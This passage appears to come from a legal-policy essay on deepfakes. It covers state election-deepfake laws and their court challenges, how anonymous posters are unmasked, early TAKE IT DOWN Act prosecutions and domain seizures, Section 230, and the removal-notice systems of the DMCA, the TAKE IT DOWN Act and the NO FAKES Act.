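Montana's law looks milder because advertisers can comply by adding a disclaimer. It covers AI-generated ads that depict a candidate or party "with the intent to injure the reputation" of either or otherwise deceive a voter, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Violations can bring civil and criminal penalties.

Accountability in State Government, a committee run by the former Republican legislator Dan Bartel, sent voters altered photographs of state legislators. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), a page by the committee's lawyers, some photographs showed candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins, to criticise their votes on gender. Another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump, to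 criticise a vote for a higher fuel tax. Three candidates complained, and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, Chris Gallus, opened investigations. Bartel sued in May 2026.

On the eve of the August hearing, Gallus declared that all the images were plainly satire and that he would dismiss the complaints. He was surely right about the petrol pump. The pride flags are a closer call, since politicians do pose with flags and a voter glancing at a leaflet might think the photograph was real. Either way, he thought the exemption was obvious but applied it only after a federal lawsuit, four months after the first complaint in April.

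Judge Susan Watters ruled that his change of mind did not end the case. In her order of 16 September, summarised in AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she held that the law probably violates the First Amendment because it discriminates by content and viewpoint and is not narrowly tailored. Montana's rule let a candidate publish a flattering AI portrait without a disclaimer but required one from a critic who used the same software, even though either could mislead voters.

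The order protects only Bartel and his committee, and it let them run the ads they had planned for the general election, as Lutey reported. Watters cited *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court told federal judges to stop issuing orders that protect people outside the case. Every other committee in Montana still has to print the disclaimer or bring its own suit. So a law can keep chilling speech for years after a judge finds it probably unconstitutional.

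Hawaii's ban applied for about nine months of every election year and punished people for risking harm, even if none followed. The Babylon Bee and a local satirist, Dawn O'Brien, challenged it in June 2025, and a federal judge in Honolulu held it unconstitutional in January 2026. A disclaimer would have made their work lawful there too, but they objected to having to add one to their satire.

### South Korea's flat ban

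In December 2023, South Korea's parliament banned the use of realistic AI-made fakes for campaigning in the 90 days before an election, even if they are labelled. Labelled fakes are lawful before that period. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, about $35,000. The rule is far clearer than California's because it doesn't depend on whether the fake harmed a candidate or whether viewers understood the joke. But it also makes the parody in case B a crime during those 90 days, and an American court would have little difficulty striking it down.

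The National Election Commission found 388 illegal deepfakes before the parliamentary election of April 2024 and 10,510 before the presidential election of June 2025, 27 times as many under the same ban. The figures count only posts that officials caught, so some of the rise may come from better searching. Image and video generators also improved a great deal between the two votes. There might have been even more deepfakes without the ban, but a heavy penalty and a clear rule were not enough to keep them rare.

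### Whether elections leave time for a libel suit

The best argument for these laws is that a libel verdict comes long after the election. California's expert told Mendez that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to counter. Mendez preferred the evidence of the challengers' expert, who said Community Notes, the corrections that X's users write and attach to posts, were already working as a remedy at scale. But the Associated Press reported that two days after Musk shared the Harris video, X had still not attached a note to his post.

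So the judge was probably too optimistic about counterspeech, but a ban isn't necessarily faster. Montana's regulator reached his conclusion after the primary election. A ban can affect the current election only if a judge orders the material taken down within days or the threat of a penalty deters the speaker from publishing it. Such an order is a prior restraint on political speech, decided in a hurry, and a mistaken one in the last week of a campaign can't be corrected afterwards.

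Deterrence is a better justification for these bans, but the threat of a libel award also deters. A committee willing to pay for victory will do so under either law. Minnesota's forfeiture rule is different because it takes away the victory itself. In Becker's terms, it cuts the benefit (b), while other laws raise the penalty (s). But it applies only to candidates, and it lets prosecutors and judges undo an election, which is a serious risk when the case may depend on whether a video was realistic.

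The argument that there is too little time to correct a deepfake before an election is strongest for lies about how to vote. An election office can check in minutes whether the polling date in a recording is right, and a voter who stays at home can't vote later. Even for these lies, a conviction isn't certain. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the Biden robocalls, of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The Federal Communications Commission had already fined him $6 million for the calls' false caller ID.

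### Cases B and C

In case B, AB 2839 would have made the parodist liable for using the wrong label. Kohls had marked his video twice, but not in the state's words or at the state's size. Minnesota's law, as the Eighth Circuit reads it, treats the parodist much better, because any label that viewers will understand is enough. It is harder on the person who reshares the video without the label. The 2023 text covers someone who "reasonably should know" that a video is fake, and almost anyone who shares a political video hopes to influence the result. A voter who was honestly fooled could therefore face a criminal charge for carelessness, while a candidate suing for libel would have to prove more than carelessness to win damages. A legislature that wants to keep such a law should limit it to people who knew the video was fake.

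These laws were written for situations like Case C, but they have done little about it. Montana's law doesn't apply if the official isn't on the ballot. If the official is, Minnesota could prosecute whoever published the image, provided that it was realistic and appeared within the law's time window. The committee could expect to win an injunction of its own in California and Montana. To survive in court, a law would probably have to let only the person depicted sue, and require proof that the image was a knowing fake, that viewers took it as fact, and that it did real damage. The official can already sue for libel on those grounds. A legislature could help by providing a faster ruling, for instance through a hearing within days at which a judge decides only whether the image is genuine and doesn't order anyone to remove it. The official would then have a finding to show reporters before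 the vote, and the committee would still be free to publish.

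## Identifying and reaching anonymous offenders

The political committee in case C publishes under its own name, but the makers in cases A and D are anonymous. Even a victim with a perfect claim can't collect anything until someone identifies the person behind the account. The victim can try to do that through a lawsuit, or the police or a public agency can investigate.

### From John Doe to a name

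The victim's lawyer starts by suing "John Doe", a placeholder for the unknown poster, to get subpoenas. *Anonymous Defamation*, a guide by Minc Law, a firm that takes such cases, describes the usual steps. The lawyer first subpoenas the platform for the account details and the internet (IP) address behind the post, then subpoenas the internet provider that controls that address for the subscriber's name. If the poster paid for anything along the way, such as a domain name, billing records may also identify them. FindLaw's *Anonymous Bloggers and the First Amendment* notes that providers won't name a subscriber without a court order. Federal privacy law also stops providers from giving a private claimant the contents of anyone's messages, which police can get with a warrant.

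The most common obstacle to identifying an anonymous offender is that records expire. Minc Law says that most platforms keep IP logs for a limited period, often 90 to 180 days, and the internet provider's records may expire while the lawyer waits for the platform's answer. Police can require a provider to preserve records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a warrant. A private claimant can send a letter asking for the same thing, but a company that isn't a party to the suit can usually ignore it.

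The poster may also have hidden their IP address with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through its own computers so that the platform records the VPN's address instead. Many VPN companies keep no logs that could identify the user. If the platform is abroad and does no business in the United States, an American subpoena doesn't bind it. The lawyer then has to ask a foreign court for help, which can take months.

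Even a successful search may lead only to a household, as the internet address in the Pikesville case led to the offender's grandmother. The victim pays for the search before learning whether the offender has any money. In Maryland, as in many states, suing a John Doe doesn't extend the one-year limit for libel, so a victim who learns the offender's name in the thirteenth month may be too late.

These obstacles compound. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one victim in ten can afford to sue, that the records survive in 80% of those cases, that half of posters haven't hidden their address, and that the claimant can prove who was at the keyboard half the time. The chance of liability is then 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2%, the figure used earlier for the anonymous offender. If every platform kept its logs for long enough, the chance would rise only to 2.5%. If somebody else paid for the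 search, so that half of victims could sue, it would rise to 10%. But posters can push the third number close to zero by using a VPN, which costs a few dollars a month.

### When a judge will unmask a speaker

The First Amendment protects anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court threw out a $100 fine against Margaret McIntyre, who had handed out unsigned leaflets opposing a school tax. That protection does not cover defamation, but when a lawyer seeks a subpoena to identify a speaker, no court has yet decided whether the post is defamatory. Judges who demanded full proof at that stage would prevent any case from starting, but if they took the claimant's word, anyone could expose a critic by paying a filing fee.

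Most American courts start from one of two state rulings. In *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3* (2001), a company that sold software to drug firms wanted the name of somebody who had criticised its accounting and its president on a Yahoo message board. New Jersey's appeals court set four conditions for unmasking, meaning an order that makes a service reveal who is behind an account:

- The claimant must try to notify the poster, including by a message on the same board, and allow time for a reply.
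- The claimant must identify the exact statements at issue.
- The claimant must offer evidence for each element of the claim, enough to win if nobody contradicted it.
- The judge must weigh the poster's right to anonymity against the strength of that evidence and the need for the name.

Dendrite failed the third condition, because it couldn't show that the posts had done it any harm.

In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Patrick Cahill, a town councillor in Smyrna, Delaware, sued over anonymous blog posts that accused him of "character flaws" and "mental deterioration". The trial judge would have released the poster's name to any claimant acting in good faith. Delaware's Supreme Court instead required notice to the poster and enough evidence to survive summary judgment, the stage at which a judge ends a case that leaves a jury nothing to decide. It dropped the separate weighing of interests because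 it thought the evidence test already served the same purpose. It also excused claimants from proving actual malice at this stage, since nobody can show what an unknown person was thinking. The court still ruled against Cahill because no reasonable reader would have taken the posts for statements of fact.

The target in case A should pass both tests. The target's lawyer would message the account that posted the recording and file a transcript of it. The target would swear never to have said the words and submit an employer's suspension letter as evidence of harm. A forensic report would help but probably isn't essential. Under *Dendrite*, the judge would then weigh the target's interests against the poster's, which are weak when the speech is a fabricated racist rant. *Cahill* omits this balancing step, but its other requirements are much the same.

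Some courts require less. In *Hadley v. Subscriber Doe* (2015), the Illinois Supreme Court required only that the complaint be able to survive a motion to dismiss, a stage at which the judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. Under that test, the target in case A would not need a sworn statement. A politician annoyed by an accurate post would benefit far more, because they would only have to allege that the post was false. The stricter tests therefore burden genuine victims very little, and legislators who want to help those victims have no good reason to loosen them.

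The Digital Media Law Project's *Potential Legal Challenges to Anonymity* warns that claimants sometimes file John Doe suits only to learn who a speaker is, with no plan to pursue a valid claim. The speaker may contest the subpoena, but that takes a lawyer, and an employee who has criticised the boss is in trouble once their name is revealed.

The test is weaker still in copyright law, where an owner can get an identifying subpoena from a court clerk without first persuading a judge. In 2020 an anonymous Twitter user called CallMeMoneyBags posted photographs of a woman with comments mocking a billionaire's private life. A little-known company then acquired the copyright in the photographs and demanded the user's name. One judge ordered Twitter to comply, partly because the user hadn't come forward to defend the posts. Twitter, a large company with lawyers to contest the demand, got that order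 overturned in 2022. The second judge found that the posts were fair use and that unmasking the user could do serious First Amendment harm. The 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act copied the clerk's subpoena for digital replicas, which would have given the same shortcut to a politician who disliked a parody.

Recordings raise a problem that *Dendrite* and *Cahill* did not involve. The main evidence that a recording is fake is the target's sworn denial, but the subject of a genuine recording can swear the same thing. A whistle-blower who leaked a real rant could lose anonymity because the target lied. A judge can reduce that risk by asking for the file to be examined before releasing the name, at least where the target has power over the likely source.

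### The first prosecutions under the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Police have stronger tools than private claimants, and a new reason to use them now that publishing a sexual forgery is a federal crime. The first person convicted of it was James Strahler II of Columbus, Ohio, who pleaded guilty in April 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he had harassed at least six women since December 2024 with threats and nude images, some real and some AI-generated. He sent fake pornographic videos of one victim to her co-workers.

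Tracing Strahler took very little technical work. *Fake Images and Real Victims*, Beck's account of the first federal cases, describes how a woman began receiving the images from unknown numbers and told her friends, including Strahler, who texted that his heart hurt to see it happening to her. She went to the police in Hilliard, Ohio, who questioned him two days later, and he confessed. In April 2025, while he was under an order to stay away from her, her co-workers began receiving images. Police then seized his phone and found evidence of other victims. Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law* (2026), citing the affidavit, reports that two more victims called in June and that local officers turned to federal investigators, who arrested him that month.

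Strahler's phone held more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models. He had posted over 700 images to a site devoted to child sexual abuse, and investigators flagged another 2,400 images and videos on the phone. In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The single forgery count carries at most three years, so most of the sentence must rest on the other charges, which were cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children. The sentence is therefore a poor guide to the penalty for a fake nude alone. It is also discouraging that Strahler continued after a confession and an arrest, when he had no reason left to think he was anonymous.

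The next two defendants had no known connection to most of the women they depicted. On 19 May 2026, a year after the Act became law, agents arrested Cornelius Shannon, 51, in New Jersey and Arturo Hernandez, 20, in Texas. Prosecutors in Brooklyn brought the charges, which are unproven. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that Shannon published at least 360 albums of forgeries depicting about 90 women, and that Hernandez published about 113 albums depicting about 50. Many of the women were famous. Hernandez's albums also depicted private people, and *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (Offenhartz, 2026) reported that some were recent high-school graduates.

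Both had left evidence of their identities online. Beck reports that the FBI matched Shannon's profile picture on the pornography site to his driving-licence records. Hernandez had used anonymous email addresses, but according to FindLaw (2026), he reused similar account names and ran an Instagram account under his own name that listed an email address linked to the uploads. An IP address led to the town where he had gone to high school.

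Beck counted three people charged under the Act by mid-July 2026, fourteen months after it became law, far fewer than the requests on the 4chan board that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed. Charges under other laws fill part of the gap. In March 2026, two teenage boys in Pennsylvania got probation for making explicit AI images of classmates, according to Offenhartz. In June, a federal grand jury in Georgia indicted Anthony Belford of New York for cyberstalking a college student. The U.S. Department of Justice's *New York Man Faces Federal Cyberstalking Charge After Posting AI-Generated Nude Images* (2026) alleges that he posted fake nudes and, posing as the victim, sent racist messages to student groups. These allegations nearly combine cases A and D. The alleged conduct ended in March 2025, before the Act became law, and the indictment came more than a year later.

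### Seizing the websites

Prosecutors can sometimes seize a site's domain name before they can arrest anyone who runs it. In June 2026 federal agents seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of sexual forgeries of famous women. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, Italian police had alerted the Americans. American investigators then shared their evidence with France under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty whose members help one another obtain electronic evidence. French authorities ran their own investigation, arrested a man in Nice on 10 June and seized cryptocurrency. These were the department's first domain seizures under the Act.

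Verisign, an American company, runs the registry for .com addresses, so US authorities with a warrant can redirect a site's visitors to a police notice wherever its owner and servers are. But the files stay on the server, and the owner can reopen the site under an ending that a foreign registry controls. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, said in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* that operators often buy several addresses to avoid being taken offline. The arrest in Nice probably did more lasting damage than the loss of the two addresses.

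The Manhattan District Attorney then seized 12 domains in September. Ali (2026) reports in *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* that the sites depicted about 1,200 people, most of them public figures. The office said it would watch for the sites reopening elsewhere. In October, the U.S. Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) announced the seizure of two domains that sold stolen intimate images and the arrest of a 25-year-old in northern France. Those images were real, but the same cooperation between American and French investigators would work for forgeries.

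A judge grants a seizure warrant on probable cause, before any trial, so a mistake can shut down a whole site. In 2010 federal agents seized Dajaz1, a hip-hop blog, over alleged copyright infringement, and returned it about a year later without charging anyone. The risk is small for a site that advertises itself as deepfake pornography, but it would be much larger for a general forum where a few users post forgeries.

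### Civil cases by public bodies

A public body can also sue in civil court, where the standard of proof is lower and no victim has to pay for the case. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that turned ordinary photographs into fake nudes and had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. By mid-2025 one operator had agreed to pay $100,000, and the city said that ten sites were offline or no longer accessible from California. That is quick progress for a lawsuit with some defendants abroad, though the payment looks small relative to the traffic. In July 2026, according to Beck, Chiu also wrote to Apple and Google demanding that they remove 13 such apps from their stores.

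Australia has pursued an individual poster in the same way. Its online-safety regulator ordered Anthony Rotondo to remove sexual forgeries of prominent Australian women that he had posted on MrDeepfakes. Rotondo, who was living in the Philippines, replied that the notice meant nothing to him because he wasn't an Australian resident. Police arrested him for contempt after he travelled to Australia, and a court later imposed a penalty of AU$343,000, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). The regulator had known who he was from early on but couldn't enforce its order until he came to Australia. A penalty of that size has little practical effect on an offender who stays away.

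### Which offenders get caught

Someone with a grudge usually has a history with the target, which gives police a suspect before they have any technical evidence. Strahler's first known victim was a former girlfriend, and Eric Eiswert named Darien to detectives on the first day. Police can then look for evidence on the suspect's phone, which matters because, as Koltai said, investigators can rarely tell which AI tool somebody used without access to their devices or browsing history.

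Prolific posters are easier to catch because each upload is another chance to make a mistake. If each album had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of giving its maker away, a figure invented for illustration, the risk after *n* albums would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 11% for the 113 albums attributed to Hernandez and 30% for Shannon's 360. In practice, one reused account name can expose everything at once, but the risk should rise with volume in much this way. Businesses are exposed because customers have to be able to find and pay them, and investigators can do the same.

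Strangers who post one fake from a throwaway account and then stop rarely appear in these cases. The chance of liability (*p*) therefore varies by offender. It may be high for an ex-partner whom the victim suspects, moderate for somebody with hundreds of uploads, and close to zero for the careful stranger. The actual figures can't be calculated from the known cases, because nobody has counted the offenders who got away. Publicity about arrests may not deter careful strangers, since the details that Beck and FindLaw report also show other offenders which mistakes to avoid.

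In case D, the poster is more likely to be caught than the throwaway account suggests, because few people have both the photograph and a reason to post it, and teenagers talk to each other. Matthew Faranda-Diedrich, a lawyer who handles such cases, told Michigan Public that in most of them both victims and perpetrators were 14 to 16, and he wants schools to call the police as soon as they find out. A quick call also lets police have the platform's logs preserved. A student who expects the school to act within days has more reason to fear that than a federal sentence that will probably never apply to a minor.

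In Case A, detectives or a well-funded lawyer have a fair chance of identifying the offender if the target can guess who made the recording. Otherwise, identification depends entirely on logs that may be gone within three months. Legislators could let private claimants freeze those records for a fixed period, as police already can, while keeping the *Dendrite* or *Cahill* test for any request to see them. This would not harm critics, because the platform would withhold their names until a judge had reviewed the evidence. The judge could also appoint an examiner, at public expense for victims who can't pay, to test the recording before anyone learns who posted it.

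## Platform immunity and duties to remove content

Even when nobody can trace the poster, the victim knows which platform is showing the fake. The platform is easy to find, has money, and can delete copies that a judgment against the poster would not remove. In Shavell's terms, it is the richer party with some control over the harm. Quick removal also reduces the offender's benefit (b), which penalties do not change. A fake that disappears within an hour delivers less revenge, even if the offender goes unpunished. American law nevertheless protects platforms from most suits over what their users post.

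### What Section 230 blocks

Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service, or a user of one, as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The leading case on it involved an impersonation. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an unknown person used an AOL message board to advertise T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. The advertisement told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran in Seattle, who had nothing to do with the shirts. Zeran got death threats and, at the peak, an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL deleted the first advertisement after he complained, but more appeared.

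In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Zeran sued AOL for being too slow to remove libellous posts about him. He relied on the rule for distributors, under which a bookshop that learns a book is libellous and keeps selling it can be liable. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 blocks this kind of claim too. The judges reasoned that a service liable once notified would have to investigate every complaint or delete the post. They thought deleting would be easier, so anyone who disliked a post could get it removed by complaining.

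Winning a lawsuit against the poster may not get the content removed either. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a San Francisco lawyer won a default judgment against the person who posted a defamatory Yelp review, and the trial court ordered Yelp to take the review down. The California Supreme Court threw out the order to Yelp, with three of the four justices in the majority relying on Section 230. So the target in case A could prove in court that the recording is fake and still have to ask the platform to remove it voluntarily.

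### The exception for intellectual property

Section 230 has exceptions, including one for federal crimes and one for "any law pertaining to intellectual property". The second clearly covers copyright, but courts disagree about whether it covers a state's right of publicity.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), a publisher of nude photographs sued companies that provided web hosting and payment services to sites using its pictures, partly under publicity rights its models had assigned to it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, read Section 230's intellectual property exception as covering only federal intellectual property law. The court reasoned that state laws differ widely and that exposing a website to all of them would defeat the purpose of a national immunity.

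The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). A shop's security camera had photographed Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia television presenter, and the picture appeared in online advertisements, including one on Facebook for a dating app. The court voted 2–1 to let her sue Facebook under Pennsylvania's publicity statute. The majority said Congress had written "any law" and had not limited the exception to federal law. The Third Circuit's reading fits the text better, though the Ninth Circuit was right about the consequences for websites.

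Few victims of a character attack can rely on *Hepp*. The Third Circuit stressed that its ruling was narrow and that Hepp was protecting the commercial value of her identity, but in cases A and D nobody has used the victim's face or voice to sell anything. The NO FAKES Act would settle the disagreement for its own new right. The U.S. Senate text classifies that right as intellectual property under Section 230, so a platform could not claim immunity from it anywhere in the country.

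### Attempts to repeal or narrow the law

In December 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill becomes law, giving Congress time to agree on a replacement. Members of both parties have proposed repeal for years without success, and Congress has substantially narrowed Section 230 only once, in a 2018 law on sex trafficking. Durbin also co-sponsors the NO FAKES Act, which would keep Section 230 and rely on its exception for intellectual property.

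Courts have narrowed the immunity more than Congress has. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit let a mother sue over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, to whom TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of a choking "challenge". The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech. On that reasoning, a platform keeps its immunity if it only stores the fake in case A, but may lose it by recommending the fake to thousands of users. Other courts have treated recommendations as part of ordinary publishing, which the immunity covers.

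After repeal, the target in case A would still need a claim such as defamation and proof of fault, so platforms would not be automatically liable. Repeal would probably restore the distributor rule that Zeran argued for, along with the incentive to delete content that worried the judges in his case. Congress has in effect already adopted that rule for particular subjects and added procedures.

### Copyright notices

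The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 protects a service from paying damages for its users' copyright infringement if the service removes infringing material on notice. The copyright owner sends a signed notice that identifies the work and the location of the copy. The service removes the copy "expeditiously" and tells the person who posted it. That person can send a counter-notice, signed under penalty of perjury, which gives a name and address and accepts that the owner may sue. The service forwards the counter-notice to the owner and restores the material after ten to fourteen business days unless the owner has gone to court.

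Copyright in a picture or recording belongs to whoever made it, so the target of a fake often has no copyright claim. Selfies are an exception because the person in the picture also took it. If someone uses an app to turn a selfie into a fake nude, the person who took the selfie can send a copyright notice for the fake. Victims of sexual forgeries have used this route because they lacked a better one.

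### The 48-hour duty

Section 3 of U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives the person shown in an intimate image the right to ask a platform to remove it. The request must contain a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image was published without consent. The person doesn't need to know who posted the image. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies".

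The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty covers public websites and apps that mainly host what users post, and sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. It does not cover email services or broadband providers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal analysis for members of Congress. According to the same analysis, the Act's criminal provisions refer separately to "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but its removal provisions mention only "intimate visual depictions", so a platform could argue that it need not remove fakes. That argument is weak because the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal duty, tells platforms that the duty covers AI-made images.

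The Act doesn't say how the removal duty fits with Section 230. Platforms have raised Section 230 immunity against other FTC claims with mixed results, and one may raise it here. A court would probably hold that the Act prevails because it is later and more specific.

Enforcement began on 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints and said it had written to fifteen large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. The next day the FTC (2026) sent warnings to twelve "nudify" sites, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, because they seemed to offer no way to request a removal. A missing request form is the easiest violation to prove, since an investigator only has to check the site. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation. In September the FTC invited victims to report platforms that had missed the removal deadline, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down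 your intimate images* (2026). No lawsuit over the removal duty appears to have followed by early December, so it is not yet known how strictly courts will interpret "reasonable efforts".

### The notice rules in the NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would extend removal on notice to all digital replicas, including non-sexual ones. The sender would have to identify the person and the material, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and that none of the bill's exclusions, such as the one for parody, applies. The service would then have to remove the material "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible", but the bill sets no deadline in hours.

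Sites built around user uploads must also block repeat uploads by fingerprinting, which means computing a short code from the reported file and comparing it with the codes of other files. The duty applies only to copies uploaded after the service has processed a notice. Each copy already online needs its own notice, which is a serious gap when a clip spreads overnight. Fingerprinting can also remove too much, because the code identifies a file and not the reason for posting it. If a teachers' union reposted the Pikesville recording with a caption explaining that it was fake, the service would have to remove that copy too, despite the exclusion for criticism.

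Manatt notes that earlier versions of the bill gave the poster no way to contest a removal. The current text adds a counter-notice modelled on the DMCA's but harder to use. The poster must sign it on paper in front of a notary, give an address, explain which exclusion applies, and agree to be sued in federal court. The service sends a copy to the complainant. If the complainant doesn't sue, the service may restore the material no sooner than fourteen days after receiving the counter-notice, or leave it down permanently.

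| | DMCA | TAKE IT DOWN Act | NO FAKES Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to remove | Expeditiously | 48 hours | As soon as feasible |
| Other copies | Each needs a notice | Known identical copies | Later uploads with the same fingerprint, on user-upload sites |
| How the poster can object | Counter-notice, electronic signature allowed | No procedure in the Act | Counter-notice signed before a notary |
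| When material can return | After 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner sues | Whenever the platform chooses | After at least 14 days, if the platform chooses and the complainant doesn't sue |
| Cost of a knowingly false notice | Damages and legal fees | No penalty in the removal section | $25,000 or more |
| Cost to a platform of wrongly refusing | Copyright damages | Up to $53,088 per violation | $25,000 per work, or up to $750,000 without good-faith compliance |

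### Who pays for a mistake

Under all three systems, people who post lawful material lose it before they can contest the removal. The systems differ in how easily the poster can get it back. Under the DMCA, once the poster contests the removal, the material returns unless the copyright owner goes to court within about two weeks. Under the NO FAKES Act, the poster must first go to a notary, and the service can then choose whether to restore the material.

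The TAKE IT DOWN Act puts nearly the whole risk of a wrongful removal on the poster. A platform is not liable for removing a lawful image if it acts in good faith and the circumstances make unlawful publication apparent, but it may owe a penalty for wrongly refusing a request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a post earns a platform five cents and that the FTC penalises one wrongful refusal in a thousand. Ignoring a valid request then costs $53.09 on average, so keeping the post is profitable only if the platform is more than 99.9% sure that the request is bad. Paying a moderator $2 to check would cost forty times what the post earns. The penalty gives platforms no reason to check, though some large ones will because they care about their reputations and about losing users.

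The NO FAKES Act partly addresses this problem by limiting a service's liability to actual damages if it keeps material up because it reasonably believes the material isn't a digital replica. That limit doesn't cover a service that reasonably believes a replica is lawful parody, which is the judgment a platform would have to make in case B.

### Evidence of removing too much

Copyright notices provide most of the evidence on over-removal, because Google and other companies send copies of the notices they receive to a public archive called Lumen. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, examined a random sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them to Google's web search. Nearly 30% of the sampled requests were of questionable validity, and in about one in 25, the targeted material plainly wasn't the work the sender claimed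 to own.

For image search, where individuals and small businesses send more of the notices, 70% of notices raised serious questions. One prolific sender accounted for much of that figure, but more than a third of the notices from other senders were also doubtful.

A doubtful notice can still be correct, and the researchers could not count how much lawful material was removed. Automated systems that search for pirated films sent most of the web-search notices, and they make different errors from a person reporting an image of her own body. A platform can usually tell at a glance whether a picture is a nude, so requests under the TAKE IT DOWN Act may well be more accurate than those notices. Under the NO FAKES Act, a moderator would have to make harder judgments about whether a voice is real, whether its owner consented, and whether a joke is "bona fide".

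### Evidence of removing too little

Platforms that face no legal liability can be just as careless about leaving up content they should remove. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-made nude images on X, then reported half as copyright violations and half through X's form for non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours and none of the others in more than three weeks.

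The images and the platform were the same, so the difference almost certainly came from how X handled each kind of report. Copyright law could have cost X money, while Section 230 protected it from liability to the victims of the other images. The study is small and covers one company, but sampling chance doesn't explain a gap between 100% and 0%. The study shows that a legal duty can make a platform act quickly, but not that X examined the copyright claims before deleting the images.

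The test predates the 48-hour duty, and repeating it would be an inexpensive way to find out whether the duty works on X. It would reveal less about the sites that do the most harm. The anonymous owner of a forgery forum hosted abroad has as little reason to fear a $53,088 penalty as a teenager has to fear $150,000 in damages. The removal duty works best on companies with something to lose, but those companies are also the most likely to delete too much.

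The FTC suggests that platforms use hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images, to stop removed images from reappearing. It also suggests that they share the hashes, without sharing the images themselves, through StopNCII.org for adults and a similar service for minors. This could spare a victim from reporting the same forgery to dozens of platforms, if those platforms take part.

### False notices against critics

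People have long used removal notices to silence critics. In 2003, after students published internal emails about flaws in Diebold's voting machines, the company sent copyright notices to have the emails taken down. A federal court found that Diebold had knowingly misrepresented its rights, and the company paid $125,000. In 2013 a student journalist posted Straight Pride UK's answers to his questions, and the group's press officer sent a copyright notice to have the post removed. The journalist and his blog's host, Automattic, sued the press officer, who was in Britain and never came to court, and won a default judgment of about $25,000.

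Such victories are rare because the DMCA punishes only knowing misrepresentation. In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), which concerned a home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, the Ninth Circuit held that copyright owners must consider fair use before sending a notice. But an owner who sincerely concludes that a use isn't fair is not liable, even if that conclusion is wrong.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal section has no penalty for false requests, which is its clearest defect. It also omits the public-concern and harm requirements that the Act's criminal provisions apply to images of adults, so a request need only concern an intimate image published without consent. A politician might therefore get a platform to remove a clip like the South Park scene even when no prosecutor could convict the person who posted it.

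The sponsors of the NO FAKES Act have revised the bill to answer this criticism. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, lists the counter-notice first among the changes. The bill's penalty for abuse is also tougher than the DMCA's. A sender who knowingly misrepresents that a video is unauthorised, or that no exclusion applies, would owe at least $25,000 per notice. Failing to consider the exclusions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation, so careless mass notices would be expensive.

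The penalty for false notices would do less to deter a campaign that briefly considers the parody exclusion and concludes that the joke isn't "bona fide". The satirist would have to sue to collect, and the wording seems to award legal fees only to the recipient of the false notice, which is the platform. If the suit cost $50,000, the satirist could win the minimum award and still lose $25,000. The same penalty applies to a false counter-notice, which the satirist must sign under penalty of perjury even if unsure what "consistent with the public interest" means.

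A complainant who sends a notice under the bill could also learn an anonymous poster's name without the judicial review that *Dendrite* and *Cahill* require, because the committee's text keeps the 2025 version's provision for subpoenas issued by a court clerk.

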